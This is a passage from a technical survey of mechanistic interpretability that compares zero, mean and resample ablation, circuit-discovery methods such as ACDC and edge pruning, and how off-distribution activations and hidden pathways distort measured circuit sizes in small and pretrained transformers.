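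$$\frac{1-(1-2q)^n}{1-(1-2q)^8}$$

At $q = 0.5$, this is ordinary resampling and every block has an effect of 1. At a threshold of 0.3, the circuit has 15 nodes for $q = 0.2$, 7 for $q = 0.1$ and 3 for $q = 0.01$. Light editing gives larger effects to nodes near the answer because those nodes depend on more of the input.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) shows how much the threshold can matter in a trained model. Its algorithm, ACDC, works backwards from the output and removes an edge if ablating it raises the KL divergence from the full model by less than the threshold. In a four-layer model that completes the variable names in Python documentation, ACDC kept 258 of the 1,377 edges at a threshold of 0.005 and 34 at 0.095.

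The smaller circuit closely matched a 37-edge circuit that earlier researchers had worked out by hand. But it was much less faithful than the larger one, with a KL divergence of 1.2 instead of 0.33. Its mean logit difference between right and wrong completions was −1.7, compared with 0.48 for the full model, so on average it favoured the wrong names. Resemblance to a published circuit is therefore weak evidence that a threshold is right.

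### When position signals vary

The markers in the eight-action model drop out under resampling because they are the same in every sequence. They can reappear if the data makes them vary. Suppose half the sequences start at position 0 and the other half follow eight blank tokens, which count as +1. The experimenter still takes each action's value from the same-numbered action in another sequence, but the markers now run from 0 to 7 in one group and from 8 to 15 in the other, so resampling between groups changes them.

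The inserted marker comes from the wrong group half the time. The head at that position then attends to the wrong place, and any head that needs to attend to that position fails to do so. This has the same effect as losing the marker, and the answer is wrong in half of these cases. The loss is 1/4, compared with 1/2 for replacing all the actions, so every marker has a relative effect of 0.5 and the circuit grows from 15 nodes to 23. If only one sequence in ten had the blanks, the relative effect would be 0.18 and the circuit would again exclude the markers.

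Padding some of the prompts enlarges the circuit by half, even though the model is unchanged. A mean over both groups would insert a blend of two markers, and the outcome would depend on how the heads respond to that blend.

### The same difference in compiled transformers

Miller and colleagues found a real case of this in two very small transformers whose algorithms they knew exactly. *Tracr* (2023) introduced the compiler behind these models. It turns short programs into transformer weights without training, so researchers can compare a circuit with the program the model runs.

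One model, X-Proportion, outputs the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. For the input a, x, b, x, it gives 0, 0.5, 0.33 and 0.5. It has two layers with one head each, but it uses only the first layer's MLP and the second layer's head. The other model, Reverse, has three layers and reverses a list. Conmy and colleagues had used both to test ACDC, with reference circuits of 10 edges for X-Proportion and 15 for Reverse.

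Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC with two older methods, which they adapted to the task. Subnetwork Probing (SP) uses gradient descent to learn which components it can switch off, and the Head Importance Score for Pruning (HISP) estimates each component's effect from gradients. For each method, they varied the threshold and plotted the share of true edges the method found against the share of other edges it wrongly included. An area of 1 under this curve means the method separated true edges from the others perfectly.

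| Model | Replacement | ACDC | SP | HISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-Proportion | Values from other inputs | 0.679 | 0.525 | 0.679 |
| X-Proportion | Zeros | 1.000 | 0.829 | 0.679 |
| Reverse | Values from other inputs | 0.200 | 0.193 | 0.577 |
| Reverse | Zeros | 1.000 | 0.801 | 0.577 |

Miller and colleagues argue that the reference circuit was at fault when ACDC seemed to work with zeros but fail with values from other inputs. In X-Proportion, the reference circuit includes the edge from the input to the second layer's head. They inspected the program and found that the head uses only positional information from this edge. Positions don't depend on the tokens, so the edge can be left out under resampling, which preserves this information, but must stay under zero ablation, which destroys it. Conmy and colleagues had defined the true circuit as the edges needed under zero ablation, then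 penalized the methods for not finding those edges by resampling.

When Miller and colleagues defined the true circuit by resampling instead, all three methods recovered it perfectly in both models. They had also rewritten SP and HISP to score edges directly. The original versions scored nodes and then included every edge between two important nodes, even if the edge itself did nothing. For those two methods, the improvement could come from either change. ACDC already tested individual edges, so its result is the clearest evidence that the reference circuit was the problem.

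Miller and colleagues' explanation assumes that position is the same in both inputs, but Conmy and colleagues write that they randomised the positional embeddings in the corrupted inputs, because otherwise they could not recover components that depend only on position. Like the shifted sequences in the eight-action example, this should make the positional edge detectable under resampling. If the randomisation applied to the runs in the table, something else must have contributed to ACDC's low scores. The perfect recovery in the later experiment holds either way.

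A later method found the same circuits as Conmy and colleagues when it used their ablation. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) reports perfect recovery of both X-Proportion and Reverse with zero ablation. Perfect scores under two different definitions of the true circuit show that a method can find the edges its ablation makes necessary, but they can't show which definition is better.

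### Is supplying position part of the task?

Miller and colleagues leave the choice of reference circuit to the researcher. The zero-ablation circuit is the right reference if working out the position is part of the task. Otherwise, the resampling circuit is the right one.

There is a good case for including positional information, because routing is a large part of what there is to explain in a distributed circuit. A model can't reverse a list without information about each item's position, and the scan in the eight-action example fails if its heads can't find the blocks they need. Anyone who tried to rebuild that model from the 15-node circuit would know which products to compute but not how each head locates its partner.

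The argument against including the markers in the circuit is that they are the same in both sequences, so they can't explain why the model answers +1 to one and −1 to the other. Most tasks also depend on position to some extent. If every circuit included the parts that supply positional information, circuits for unrelated tasks would overlap heavily while sharing little beyond the use of word order.

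Both arguments seem sound to me, and they address different questions. Leaving the markers out is reasonable as long as nobody describes the 15 nodes as everything the model needs. *Circuit Condensation* (2026), which trains models to concentrate a behaviour in fewer edges, uses values from corrupted prompts throughout and warns that its edge counts do not imply that a circuit works with all other activity set to zero.

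The same question arises for other constants. In Miller and colleagues' example of the sentences about Mary and John, the model must first predict that a name comes next and then select the right one. They recommend zero ablation for a circuit that includes the first step and mean ablation for one that includes only the second. Mean ablation only works for this purpose if the average comes from similar sentences. An average over general text would not preserve the expectation of a name, so the circuit could then need to include the first step as well.

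One can also define a known circuit without ablation. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) compiled four Tracr programs and counted a head's query, key or value as part of the circuit if it wrote something non-trivial to the residual stream. A part that writes only a constant would presumably count under this rule. The rule is easy to apply to a compiled model that runs a single program, but in a language model most heads write something on most inputs, whatever the task.

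### Known circuits in trained models

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that most weights and activations in compiled models are already zero. This is unusual and could favour zero ablation. They built a collection of 86 small transformers with known circuits but weights closer to those of ordinary trained models.

To build a transformer with a known circuit, researchers usually start from a compiled model and assign its components to heads and MLPs in a new transformer. During training, they replace a component's value in both models with its value on another input, and penalise the new model if its output differs from the compiled model's. They also replace the values of components outside the circuit in the new model, and penalise any change in its output. This second penalty is meant to stop those components from contributing to the computation.

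A component that writes the same vector on every input incurs no penalty, because swapping its value changes nothing. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that components outside the circuit can therefore still supply constants. They tested the finished models with three ablations and measured how often ablating each component changed the output. The table gives the ranges for three of the 16 main models.

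| Model | Components | Resample | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 3 | In the circuit | 1.00 | 0.71–0.80 | 0.72–0.97 |
| Case 3 | Outside | 0.00–0.09 | 0.00–0.09 | 0.00–0.43 |
| Case 4 | In the circuit | 0.71–0.99 | 0.61–0.76 | 0.82–0.98 |
| Case 4 | Outside | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00–1.00 |
| Case 20 | In the circuit | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Case 20 | Outside | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00–0.10 |

In case 4, zero ablation makes many of the outside components look essential. Their median effect is 0.75, so at least half would pass a threshold of 0.3. We would expect this if they supply constants that the rest of the model relies on. The pattern is uncommon, however. In 14 of the 16 models in the collection, no outside component has an effect above 0.12 under zero ablation.

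Gupta and colleagues suggest that the circuits may not be entirely true, or that zero ablation may be unreliable, as many researchers already believe. They also found that most components outside the circuits with large effects under zero ablation had small outputs that varied little, which fits the idea of a constant. They could not explain one exception, an MLP in case 11.

Zero ablation can also make a circuit look smaller. At a threshold of 0.3 on these effects, zero ablation would drop every true component in cases 20, 26 and 36, while resampling would keep them all. In the eight-action example, zeroing a block did as much damage as resampling it, and zero ablation gave the largest circuit because it also destroyed the markers. But in a trained model, zeroing a component may do less damage than replacing its value with one from another input.

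Case 20 is the strangest result. Taken at face value, the model answers every test input correctly when a component of its circuit is fixed at zero, and none correctly when that component takes its value from another input. If so, the model doesn't need the component's information, and the whole effect of resampling is spoofing. That would be odd for a component that training forced to carry the computation, so the result may partly reflect how the experiment chose inputs or scored outputs.

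Researchers can't use these models to determine which ablation is correct, because Gupta and colleagues used resampling to decide what the circuits were. Methods that resample therefore have an advantage on them, just as methods that insert zeros did on the original Tracr circuits. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) tried to add 30 more programs to the collection with the same kind of training. For 21 of them, the trained transformer failed to reproduce the program's behaviour, and one more did not compile in time, which left eight. The benchmark therefore favours algorithms that transformers can learn through this training.

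Bayat Makou and colleagues instead trained small transformers on a task with two rules, without assigning the rules to particular components. Depending on a cue, the model had to copy a token from earlier in the prompt or ignore the prompt and recall a memorised pairing. Direct ablations showed that the rules relied on different groups of components in six of the models, and the team's circuit search then detected the difference. This is some evidence that the search works, but the reference used to check it again comes from ablation.

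None of this tests the position-by-position counts in the eight-action example. Gupta and colleagues treat each head or MLP as one component across all positions, and Bayat Makou and colleagues define circuits by edges between components without distinguishing positions.

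## How do off-distribution activations change the set judged necessary?

The eight-action model multiplies whatever value it receives, so a wrong block only makes the product wrong. Trained models are less predictable because their later layers were trained only on activations that real inputs produce, and an ablation often inserts other activations. The model's response to these can make the ablated component look more or less important than it is.

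### Unnatural vectors and unnatural combinations

An ablation may replace a component's output with a vector that the component never produces on any input. Zero ablation is the obvious example, but mean ablation can do this too. Suppose a head encodes which of three rotations has occurred as one of three points spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1. The mean of the three points is the centre of the circle, which is at a distance of 1 from each of them and has no angle for a later layer to use.

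Resample ablation avoids this problem because every inserted vector comes from a real input. It can still cause spoofing by conflict, in which one position encodes state A and another encodes state B, even though no input produces both.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that such combinations are hard to avoid. Suppose the natural values of a two-number activation fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin. Combining the first number of $(r, 0)$ with the second number of $(0, r)$, both natural points, gives $(r, r)$, which is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre and therefore outside the disc. In general, mixing numbers from natural activations is guaranteed to produce a natural activation only if every value of each number can occur with every value of the others. The proof also works if we replace each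 number with the whole vector at one token position, although Grant and colleagues do not take this step.

The eight-action model happens to meet the condition. Each position stores one sign per layer, and all 256 combinations of eight signs can occur, so a resampled block always fits some sequence. This would change if positions stored overlapping information, for example if each original action stayed in the residual stream next to the newer block. After layer 1, position 1 would hold $a_1$ and $a_0a_1$, which together determine $a_0$. Position 0 would also hold $a_0$, and position 2 would hold $a_2$ and $a_1a_2$, which together determine $a_1$. A vector from another sequence would then be consistent with both neighbours only if it had the same $a_0$ and $a_1$, which would make it identical to the original. The other three quarters of draws would contradict at least one neighbour.

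Counterfactual patching creates fewer contradictions. If the paired sequence differs only in $a_0$, the vector inserted at position 1 contradicts position 0 but agrees with position 2. Li and Janson think the method is so popular mainly because pairs that share most of their tokens are less likely to give the model conflicting information. They expect optimal ablation to reduce conflict by finding a constant that signals missing information or is compatible with many inputs.

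### Contradictions can enlarge the circuit

Grant and colleagues give a small example in which an unnatural combination makes an irrelevant part look important. A layer computes

$$y = h_1 - h_2 + \tfrac12 h_3 + \tfrac12 h_4$$

and the model's decision depends on the sign of $y$. On natural inputs $h_1$ always equals $h_2$, so the two cancel and only $h_3$ and $h_4$ matter. Let one input give (1, 1, 1, 1) and another (3, 3, −1, −1). Copying $h_2$ from the second input into the first gives (1, 3, 1, 1), and $y$ falls from 1 to −1. Copying $h_3$ instead lowers $y$ only to 0. A ranking by effect would put the two numbers that cancel above the two that matter.

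Grant and colleagues consider exact cancellation unlikely in practical models. But any computation that disrupts the output when activations contradict each other would have a similar effect, and in a distributed circuit it could involve many positions. Suppose the eight-action model had a final step that compared every stored block with the original actions and made the model guess if any block disagreed. The blocks always match the actions on natural inputs, so removing this step and the 17 blocks that don't feed the answer wouldn't change the model's output on those inputs.

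Resampling any of those 17 blocks would still look harmful. The block changes sign half the time, and when it does, the model guesses and is wrong half the time. That gives a relative effect of 0.5, above the threshold of 0.3, so the test keeps all 32 blocks instead of 15. With pairs that differ only in $a_0$, the circuit grows from four blocks to 15, because 15 of the 32 blocks contain $a_0$. Real models may have nothing this strict, but the example shows how blocks that aren't needed for the answer could enter a circuit.

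Mixing activations from two inputs can change a language model's output more than replacing the entire input. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, studied movie reviews in which the adjective and the verb carry the sentiment. They copied the full activations at those two words from a review with the opposite sentiment, and kept the original review's activations at the other positions. In Pythia-410m, a small open language model, this moved the output 120.3% as far at layer 14 as replacing the entire input did, and 121.7% as far at layer 15. The mixture had a larger effect than full replacement in only one of the seven models they tested.

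In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) found a related effect in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification. They replaced the outputs of attention heads with values from sentences with three different names. Replacing the 26 heads of the published circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but replacing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. When only the circuit was replaced, the other 118 heads still processed the original sentence and pushed the model towards the wrong name. Lost information alone can't explain the larger drop, because replacing all the heads removes at least as much information.

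Their measure of interaction compares two consistent runs with two mixed ones:

$$\mathrm{INT} = \left[Y(a) + Y(a')\right] - \left[Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a', M(a))\right]$$

Here $Y(a)$ is the output on input $a$, and $Y(a, M(a'))$ is the output on $a$ when component $M$ has its value from $a'$. INT is zero if the effects of the component and the rest of the model are additive. Otherwise it tends to grow with the distance between the component's two values, the change in the rest of the model, and the curvature of the later computation. Pairs of similar inputs should therefore cause less interaction than pairs of unrelated inputs.

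Two components may naturally work only in combination, so a large interaction does not prove that the model is responding to a contradiction. But compiled transformers are a poor test for this problem because they often lack the interaction. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 Tracr programs in InterpBench, and in 99 of them the interaction was practically zero for every component and input pair. Such models could have well-defined circuits, but we could still learn little from them about how trained models handle mixed states.

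### Unused pathways can shrink it or give credit to the wrong part

An intervention can also activate a computation that the model does not use on natural inputs. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, described this for patches that copy only one direction of an activation. In a version with a two-number activation, which Tanyel and Ayvaz also use, changing the input changes only the first number, by 1, and the later layers read only the second. Copying the whole activation therefore has no effect on the output. But copying only the change along the diagonal direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ moves the activation by $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. This changes the second number and therefore the output, so the experimenter may conclude that this activation carries the answer.

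Grant and colleagues use the term hidden pathway for any unit, direction or subcircuit that is inactive on natural activations in a given context but influences behaviour under an intervention. If the pathway produces the answer the experimenter expects, the experimenter credits the wrong part of the model. If it compensates for an ablation, a part that the model normally uses can look unnecessary.

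Suppose the eight-action model had a dormant route for each of the six blocks between the input and the final answer. If a block is 0, a value no sequence produces, its route recomputes the product from the original actions. Mean ablation would then keep only the eight actions and the answer, nine blocks instead of 15. Resampling would still keep all 15, because it uses the natural values +1 and −1, which don't activate the routes. The nine-block circuit would leave out six blocks that the model uses on every natural input.

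A dormant route might explain case 20 in Gupta and colleagues' collection, where zeroing a component did no damage but resampling it ruined every answer. The published effects are also consistent with a simpler explanation, that all the harm from resampling was spoofing.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues define an intervened activation as divergent if it lies outside the set that natural inputs of the intended class produce. Divergence is not always a problem. If $\psi$ is the later computation and $X$ a set of activations, the behavioural null-space is

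$$\mathcal{N}(\psi, X) = \{\, v : \psi(x + v) = \psi(x) \ \text{for all } x \in X \,\}$$

Adding any vector in this set leaves the output unchanged, even if it produces an unnatural combination of activations. For example, if later layers depend only on the sign of a number, replacing 5 with 2 makes no difference, even if 2 never occurs alongside the other activations.

Divergence from the normal activation distribution has been called "pernicious" when it activates a hidden pathway or causes a change that appears only in other contexts. Whether it does harm depends on what a researcher is claiming. For example, an activation that leaves the final output unchanged may still mislead someone studying an intermediate layer.

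Grant and colleagues' main example of a hidden pathway has three units that output zero unless their input is positive. A positive total means class A. Each of two natural class-A inputs activates one of the first two units, and two class-B inputs activate none. Adding the difference between the class means to both class-B activations makes the network classify both as A, but by different mechanisms. For one input, the total of 0.5 comes entirely from the third unit, which no natural input activates. For the other, the total of 0.25 comes from the first unit, which one of the natural class-A inputs also activates.

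When Grant and colleagues move the patched activations to the nearest point between the natural class-A activations, both totals fall to zero. They take this to confirm that divergence caused the effect. But that point is the average of the two class-A activations, which the network doesn't classify as class A either. Like the centre of the circle, the average lies between natural values but isn't a natural value itself. The projection therefore doesn't show what a natural class-A activation would have done.

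They add a number representing context to this network to show how an intervention can appear harmless in one context and change the answer in another. With the third unit active, the network answers A when the context number is below 0.75 but switches to a third class between 0.75 and 1. Without the intervention, no context number below 1 leads to that class. Similarly, an ablation that leaves a state-tracking model's final answer intact on one sequence could change it on another.

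To see whether divergence occurs in practice, Grant and colleagues examined three existing methods:

- adding the difference between two mean activations
- replacing activations with reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes an activation using a small number of features
- distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to learn which directions to copy between inputs

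They measured how far, on average, the intervened activations would have to move to match the natural ones. All three methods produced activations farther from the natural set than natural samples were from each other. They didn't measure zero, mean or resample ablation of single components.

One proposed remedy adds a penalty to DAS. For each intervention, the method averages natural activations that have the values the patch should produce, then penalises the patched activation for differing from that average in distance or direction. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, small penalties reduced divergence without reducing the success rate. In a synthetic task with ten classes, using the penalty as the only training objective reduced the distance along the two relevant dimensions from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. The learned directions also transferred better to classes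 outside the training set.

Grant and colleagues note that the penalty reduces all divergence, harmless or not, and doesn't guarantee that hidden pathways stay inactive. The penalty's target is an average, which can itself be off-distribution if natural activations with the same value lie on a curve.

### Planting silent pathways

In ordinary models, nobody knows which interventions succeed through a hidden pathway, so Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, added such pathways to four pretrained language models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. They ran about 1.4 million interventions on two tasks, choosing a verb that agrees with its subject and choosing a pronoun that matches a person's gender.

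Each planted unit computes

$$a(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(u^\top \tilde{x} - b)$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the input to an MLP at the last position, $u$ is a chosen direction, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Liu and Chen set $b$ above the largest value of $u^\top \tilde{x}$ on any benchmark prompt. Every unit is therefore silent on those prompts, and the model's answers don't change. An intervention that pushes the activation past $b$ switches the unit on.

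Of the four versions, one uses new silent units, one drives an existing neuron, and one spreads the effect over 64 neurons. The fourth spreads it over 128 neurons but keeps each one within its natural range, so only the combination is unnatural. This version is the closest to the problem with resampling, though it combines neurons in one layer rather than vectors at several positions.

After each intervention, Liu and Chen switched the planted pathways off. If a successful answer then flipped, they counted the intervention as having succeeded by the wrong mechanism. This gave them known cases for testing detectors, including several that measure how far the changed activation lies from natural ones.

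They also introduced a test of the later computation, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC). It reruns the intervention while keeping later MLP neurons within the ranges they have on natural inputs with the same answer. If LD is the original logit difference and $\mathrm{LD}_\Pi$ the one after this restriction, then

$$\mathrm{HPC} = \frac{\max\left(0,\; \mathrm{sign}(\mathrm{LD})\,(\mathrm{LD} - \mathrm{LD}_\Pi)\right)}{\mathrm{median}_x |\mathrm{LD}(x)|}$$

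Suppose an intervention gives a logit difference of 4, the restriction reduces it to 1, and the typical natural difference is 3. HPC is then 1, which means the intervention got as much evidence from out-of-range activity as a typical natural input provides. A variant first moves the later activations towards nearby natural ones, so it can also respond to unusual combinations.

The table shows how well each method separated wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and a score below 0.5 means genuine successes tended to look more suspicious than wrong-mechanism ones.

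| Method | Pathway visible in single neurons | Only the combination is unnatural |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest natural activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Distance adjusted for natural variation (Mahalanobis) | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Grant and colleagues' test of the off-distribution part | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| HPC with natural ranges | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| HPC with nearby natural activations | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

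Distance at the site of the intervention was often misleading. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking change can alter the answer through a hidden pathway, while altering it through the model's own mechanism often takes a larger change. HPC worked well when individual neurons left their normal range, but that is close to what it is designed to detect. On pathways where neurons stayed within that range, its results varied widely between models and tasks. For the gender task in Qwen2.5-7B, no method was reliably better than chance.

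These results raise doubts about a check in *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying models that score text. The check flags an activation if its Mahalanobis distance from natural activations exceeds 2. It then labels the activation harmless if patching it changes the output by less than 10% of the original difference, and pernicious otherwise. But if a pathway repairs the damage, the effect is small and the check would label the activation harmless. The threshold of 2 may also be too low. If a head's output has 64 dimensions and its values are roughly Gaussian, a typical natural activation is at a distance of about 8.

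### Optimised interventions and the on-manifold penalty

Liu and Chen also trained DAS on the models with planted pathways. They counted a success as pathway-dominated if the pathways supplied more than half of the final logit difference.

| Model | Gender, visible pathways | Gender, in-range | Verb agreement, visible pathways | Verb agreement, in-range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90–95% | 17% | 0.2–7% | 7% |
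| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 16% | 17–26% | 18% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 6% | 46–47% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 25% | 47–76% | 38% |

The planted pathways were an easy way to produce the required answer, especially on the gender task, so gradient descent used them even though nothing required it to. In GPT-2, DAS made little use of them on verb agreement, where the model's own signal was strong.

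Liu and Chen then ran the search without the direction that DAS had learned in the unmodified model and without the 32 directions in which the activation varied most. DAS still succeeded on 12–26% of gender examples in GPT-2 with visible pathways, all of them pathway-dominated. An experimenter without access to the planted units could mistake these successes for evidence that the remaining directions encode gender.

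During training, Liu and Chen penalised shifts in later MLP activations away from those on natural inputs with the desired answer. On the gender task in GPT-2, when the search was unrestricted, the penalty cut the share of successes that relied mostly on planted pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty was much less effective after they excluded the model's main directions, with 92–100% of the remaining successes still relying mostly on planted pathways. They tested the penalty only on GPT-2.

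The same problem appeared to be rare in models without planted pathways. No successful patch of a complete activation had an HPC above 1, and at most 0.8% of successes with the other standard methods did. The exception was DAS in Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of successes on verb agreement had an HPC above 1 after Liu and Chen excluded the direction DAS had learned without restriction and one or four of the main directions. Liu and Chen treat these as candidates rather than confirmed cases, because later layers may compensate when the test restricts their activity.

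The low rates are reassuring only about pathways that HPC can detect. When Liu and Chen applied the same threshold to planted pathways, it caught 80–94% of wrong-mechanism successes involving visible pathways, but at most 2.6% of those involving in-range pathways. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the last position, so it could miss a conflict between states stored at different positions.

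### Inferences about circuit size

These experiments show that common interventions can produce unnatural activations, and that an expected answer doesn't prove that the model used its normal mechanism. They don't show how often this changes a circuit. Neither Grant and colleagues nor Liu and Chen counted the nodes that an ablation test would keep or studied a task with a long sequence of state changes.

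The likely direction of the error depends on what the hidden pathway does. Liu and Chen mostly studied pathways that helped an intervention change the answer. In a necessity test, such a pathway would exaggerate the effect of the replaced component and could enlarge the circuit. A pathway that preserved the original answer would mask some of that effect and could shrink the circuit.

The DAS results make it more plausible that an optimised constant could activate an unused mechanism, a risk that Li and Janson consider small. But DAS copies a different value for each input, whereas a constant is the same for every input and so cannot carry the missing state of a particular sequence. The constant could repair the answers only by activating a route that recovers the state from other positions, and it is unknown whether trained state-tracking models contain such routes.

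For resampling, contradictions seem the greater danger, and longer sequences allow more of them. In a scan over 64 actions, 127 of the 448 blocks contain $a_0$, but only seven of those feed the final answer. Changing one block leaves the other 126 unchanged, and many of them may conflict with the new value. If later layers respond to these conflicts, the measured circuit could grow with the number of stored copies even though the computation behind the final answer stays the same. Replacing the overlapping blocks together would remove the contradictions, but also more of the computation.

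## What changes when positions are ablated singly, jointly or all at once?

To avoid contradictions between stored copies, an experimenter has to replace several positions together. The experimenter chooses separately how many positions to replace at once and what to put in them, but the two choices interact. A position can belong to the circuit under one combination of these choices and not under another.

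### Two copies of one state

Suppose a model stores two copies of a state $s$, $h_1$ and $h_2$, at different positions, where $s$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. A later layer adds the copies to give $y = h_1 + h_2 = 2s$. The model answers with the sign of $y$ and guesses when $y$ is 0.

| Intervention | Resulting $y$ | Wrong answers | Mean squared change in $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-ablate one copy | $s$ | 0% | 1 |
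| Mean-ablate both | 0 | 50% | 4 |
| Resample one copy | $2s$ or 0, equally often | 25% | 2 |
| Resample both from one sequence | $2s$ or $-2s$, equally often | 50% | 8 |
| Resample both from different sequences | $2s$ (¼), 0 (½) or $-2s$ (¼) | 50% | 6 |

As in the eight-action example, we compute a copy's relative effect by dividing the loss from replacing it alone by the loss from replacing everything, and we keep the position if the result is at least 0.3. If the loss is the share of wrong answers, each copy has a relative effect of 0 under mean ablation, so we drop both. Under resampling, each has a relative effect of 0.5, so we keep both. Replacing the two copies together ruins the answer with either method.

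With squared change as the loss, the relative effect of resampling one copy also depends on where the replacement values come from. The effect is 2/8 = 0.25 if the joint test takes both values from one sequence and 2/6 = 0.33 if it takes them from different sequences, so the threshold of 0.3 falls between the two.

Two values from one sequence always agree, as they do in a normal run, while two from different sequences disagree half the time. Disagreement doesn't harm the sum in this model, but it might disrupt a later layer that compared the copies. Taking all the replacements from one sequence therefore seems the safer default for a joint test, though they can still conflict with any position that is not ablated.

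If the model held a third copy of the state, neither single-position test would detect the state. Resampling one copy would leave two correct copies in the majority, so the model would never make a mistake.

### Greedy search keeps some of the copies

A greedy search tests nodes one at a time and keeps each removed node ablated while it tests the next. With three copies of the state and mean ablation, it removes the first two it tests and keeps the third. With resampling, it removes only the first, because two wrong copies can outweigh the one that remains. The circuit therefore has one position under mean ablation and two under resampling, and the search order determines which positions those are. Searching from left to right would suggest that the model keeps the state late in the sequence, while searching from right to left would suggest that it keeps the state early.

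*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses logic gates to describe how the effects of components combine. Either input to an OR gate is enough to produce the output, an AND gate needs all its inputs, and the inputs to what the paper calls an ADDER gate contribute independently. Ablating one input of an OR gate in a clean run changes nothing, but restoring either input in a corrupted run recovers the output, so restoration identifies both. With an AND gate, ablation identifies the inputs because removing any one of them stops the output, whereas restoring only one has no effect.

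They checked this in a one-layer transformer with two heads that each output 1. If $x$ is the sum of the heads' outputs, the OR version computes $1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which is 1 with either head or both and 0 with neither. They ablated with zeros and tried three search methods:

- ACDC, the greedy search described earlier, kept whichever head it tested last.
- Edge Pruning, which learns a mask over the edges, also kept one head, depending on the mask's starting values.
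- Edge attribution patching, which estimates each edge's effect from a gradient, kept neither head, because the function is flat at $x = 2$.

The heads in this toy model output constants, so mean or resample ablation would leave them unchanged and no search would find either head. The type of gate can also depend on the replacement. In the two-copy model, the copies behave like an OR gate under mean ablation. Resampling one copy gives a 25% error rate and resampling both gives 50%, which looks like an ADDER.

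Chen and colleagues propose running both tests and combining the results. They label an edge AND if only ablation finds it, OR if only restoration finds it, and ADDER if both do. In GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task, the OR gates nearly always joined heads that earlier work had assigned the same function, as one would expect of backups.

The combined search also gave more repeatable circuits. Chen and colleagues ran each search with 30 random seeds and counted the edges on which pairs of circuits disagreed. For circuits of 1,000 edges on the same task, ablation-only pairs disagreed on about 90 more edges than combined pairs when the search used Edge Pruning, and about 22 more when it used ACDC. But the two kinds of circuit were about equally faithful at a given size, which they concede makes it hard to show that the combined circuits are better. The labels also depend on the assumption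 that the two searches should return the same number of edges. If one search includes edges more readily than the other, some ADDER edges get the wrong label.

Testing every group of nodes directly would avoid these problems, but the number of groups grows too fast with the number of nodes. The 15 nodes that feed the answer in the eight-action scan form 105 pairs and 32,767 groups of any size. With 64 actions, there are 127 such nodes, which form 8,001 pairs and about $1.7 \times 10^{38}$ groups.

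### Knocking out, isolating and restoring a circuit

Researchers can test a whole circuit by knocking it out (ablating the circuit and leaving the rest of the model clean), isolating it (ablating everything outside the circuit), or restoring it (running the model on a corrupted input and pasting in the circuit's clean activations). An isolated circuit has to recompute its values from whatever inputs remain, while a restored one receives values that the full model has already computed.

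In the eight-action scan, restoring the final node alone recovers the answer every time, because its clean value is the product of all eight actions. An experimenter who isolates that node instead gets the right answer only half the time, because the node now multiplies ablated blocks. Computing the answer from the input takes all 15 nodes, plus the eight position markers if the ablation sets them to zero. With mean or resample ablation, the sizes are:

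| Question | Test | Nodes | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which stored values fix the answer? | Restore clean values in a run on another sequence | 1 | Sufficiency of stored values |
| Which nodes can compute the answer from the input? | Ablate everything else | 15 | Sufficiency of a mechanism |
| Which nodes can the model not do without? | Ablate each node alone | 15 | Necessity of each node |
| How few ablations break the answer? | Ablate groups | 1 | Necessity of a group |

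The first row shows the smallest set. Restoring any of three larger sets also recovers the answer: the two blocks at positions 3 and 7 after layer 2, the four useful blocks after layer 1, or all eight actions.

The two middle rows agree only because the scan has no redundant copies of the information it uses. In the two-copy model under mean ablation, either copy is sufficient, so neither is necessary on its own, and the answer breaks only when both are ablated.

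Chen and colleagues give a rule for which edges the smallest circuits need. A circuit that reproduces the model's output needs every AND and ADDER edge but only one edge from each OR gate. A circuit whose removal does the most damage needs every OR and ADDER edge but only one from each AND gate. They derive this rule for gates connected directly to the output, and it doesn't carry over to a chain of gates. Their illustration feeds an AND gate and an OR gate into an ADDER, with six edges in all. Under the rule, doing the most damage takes removing five of them, but cutting the two edges into the ADDER would already remove its whole output.

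In *Interpretability in the Wild*, GPT-2 small could still do the name task after losing any one MLP except the first, but it failed when all eleven later MLPs were knocked out together. Testing one MLP at a time would therefore have discarded eleven that the model needs as a group. However, some of the damage may be unrelated to names, since replacing eleven layers at once is a drastic change.

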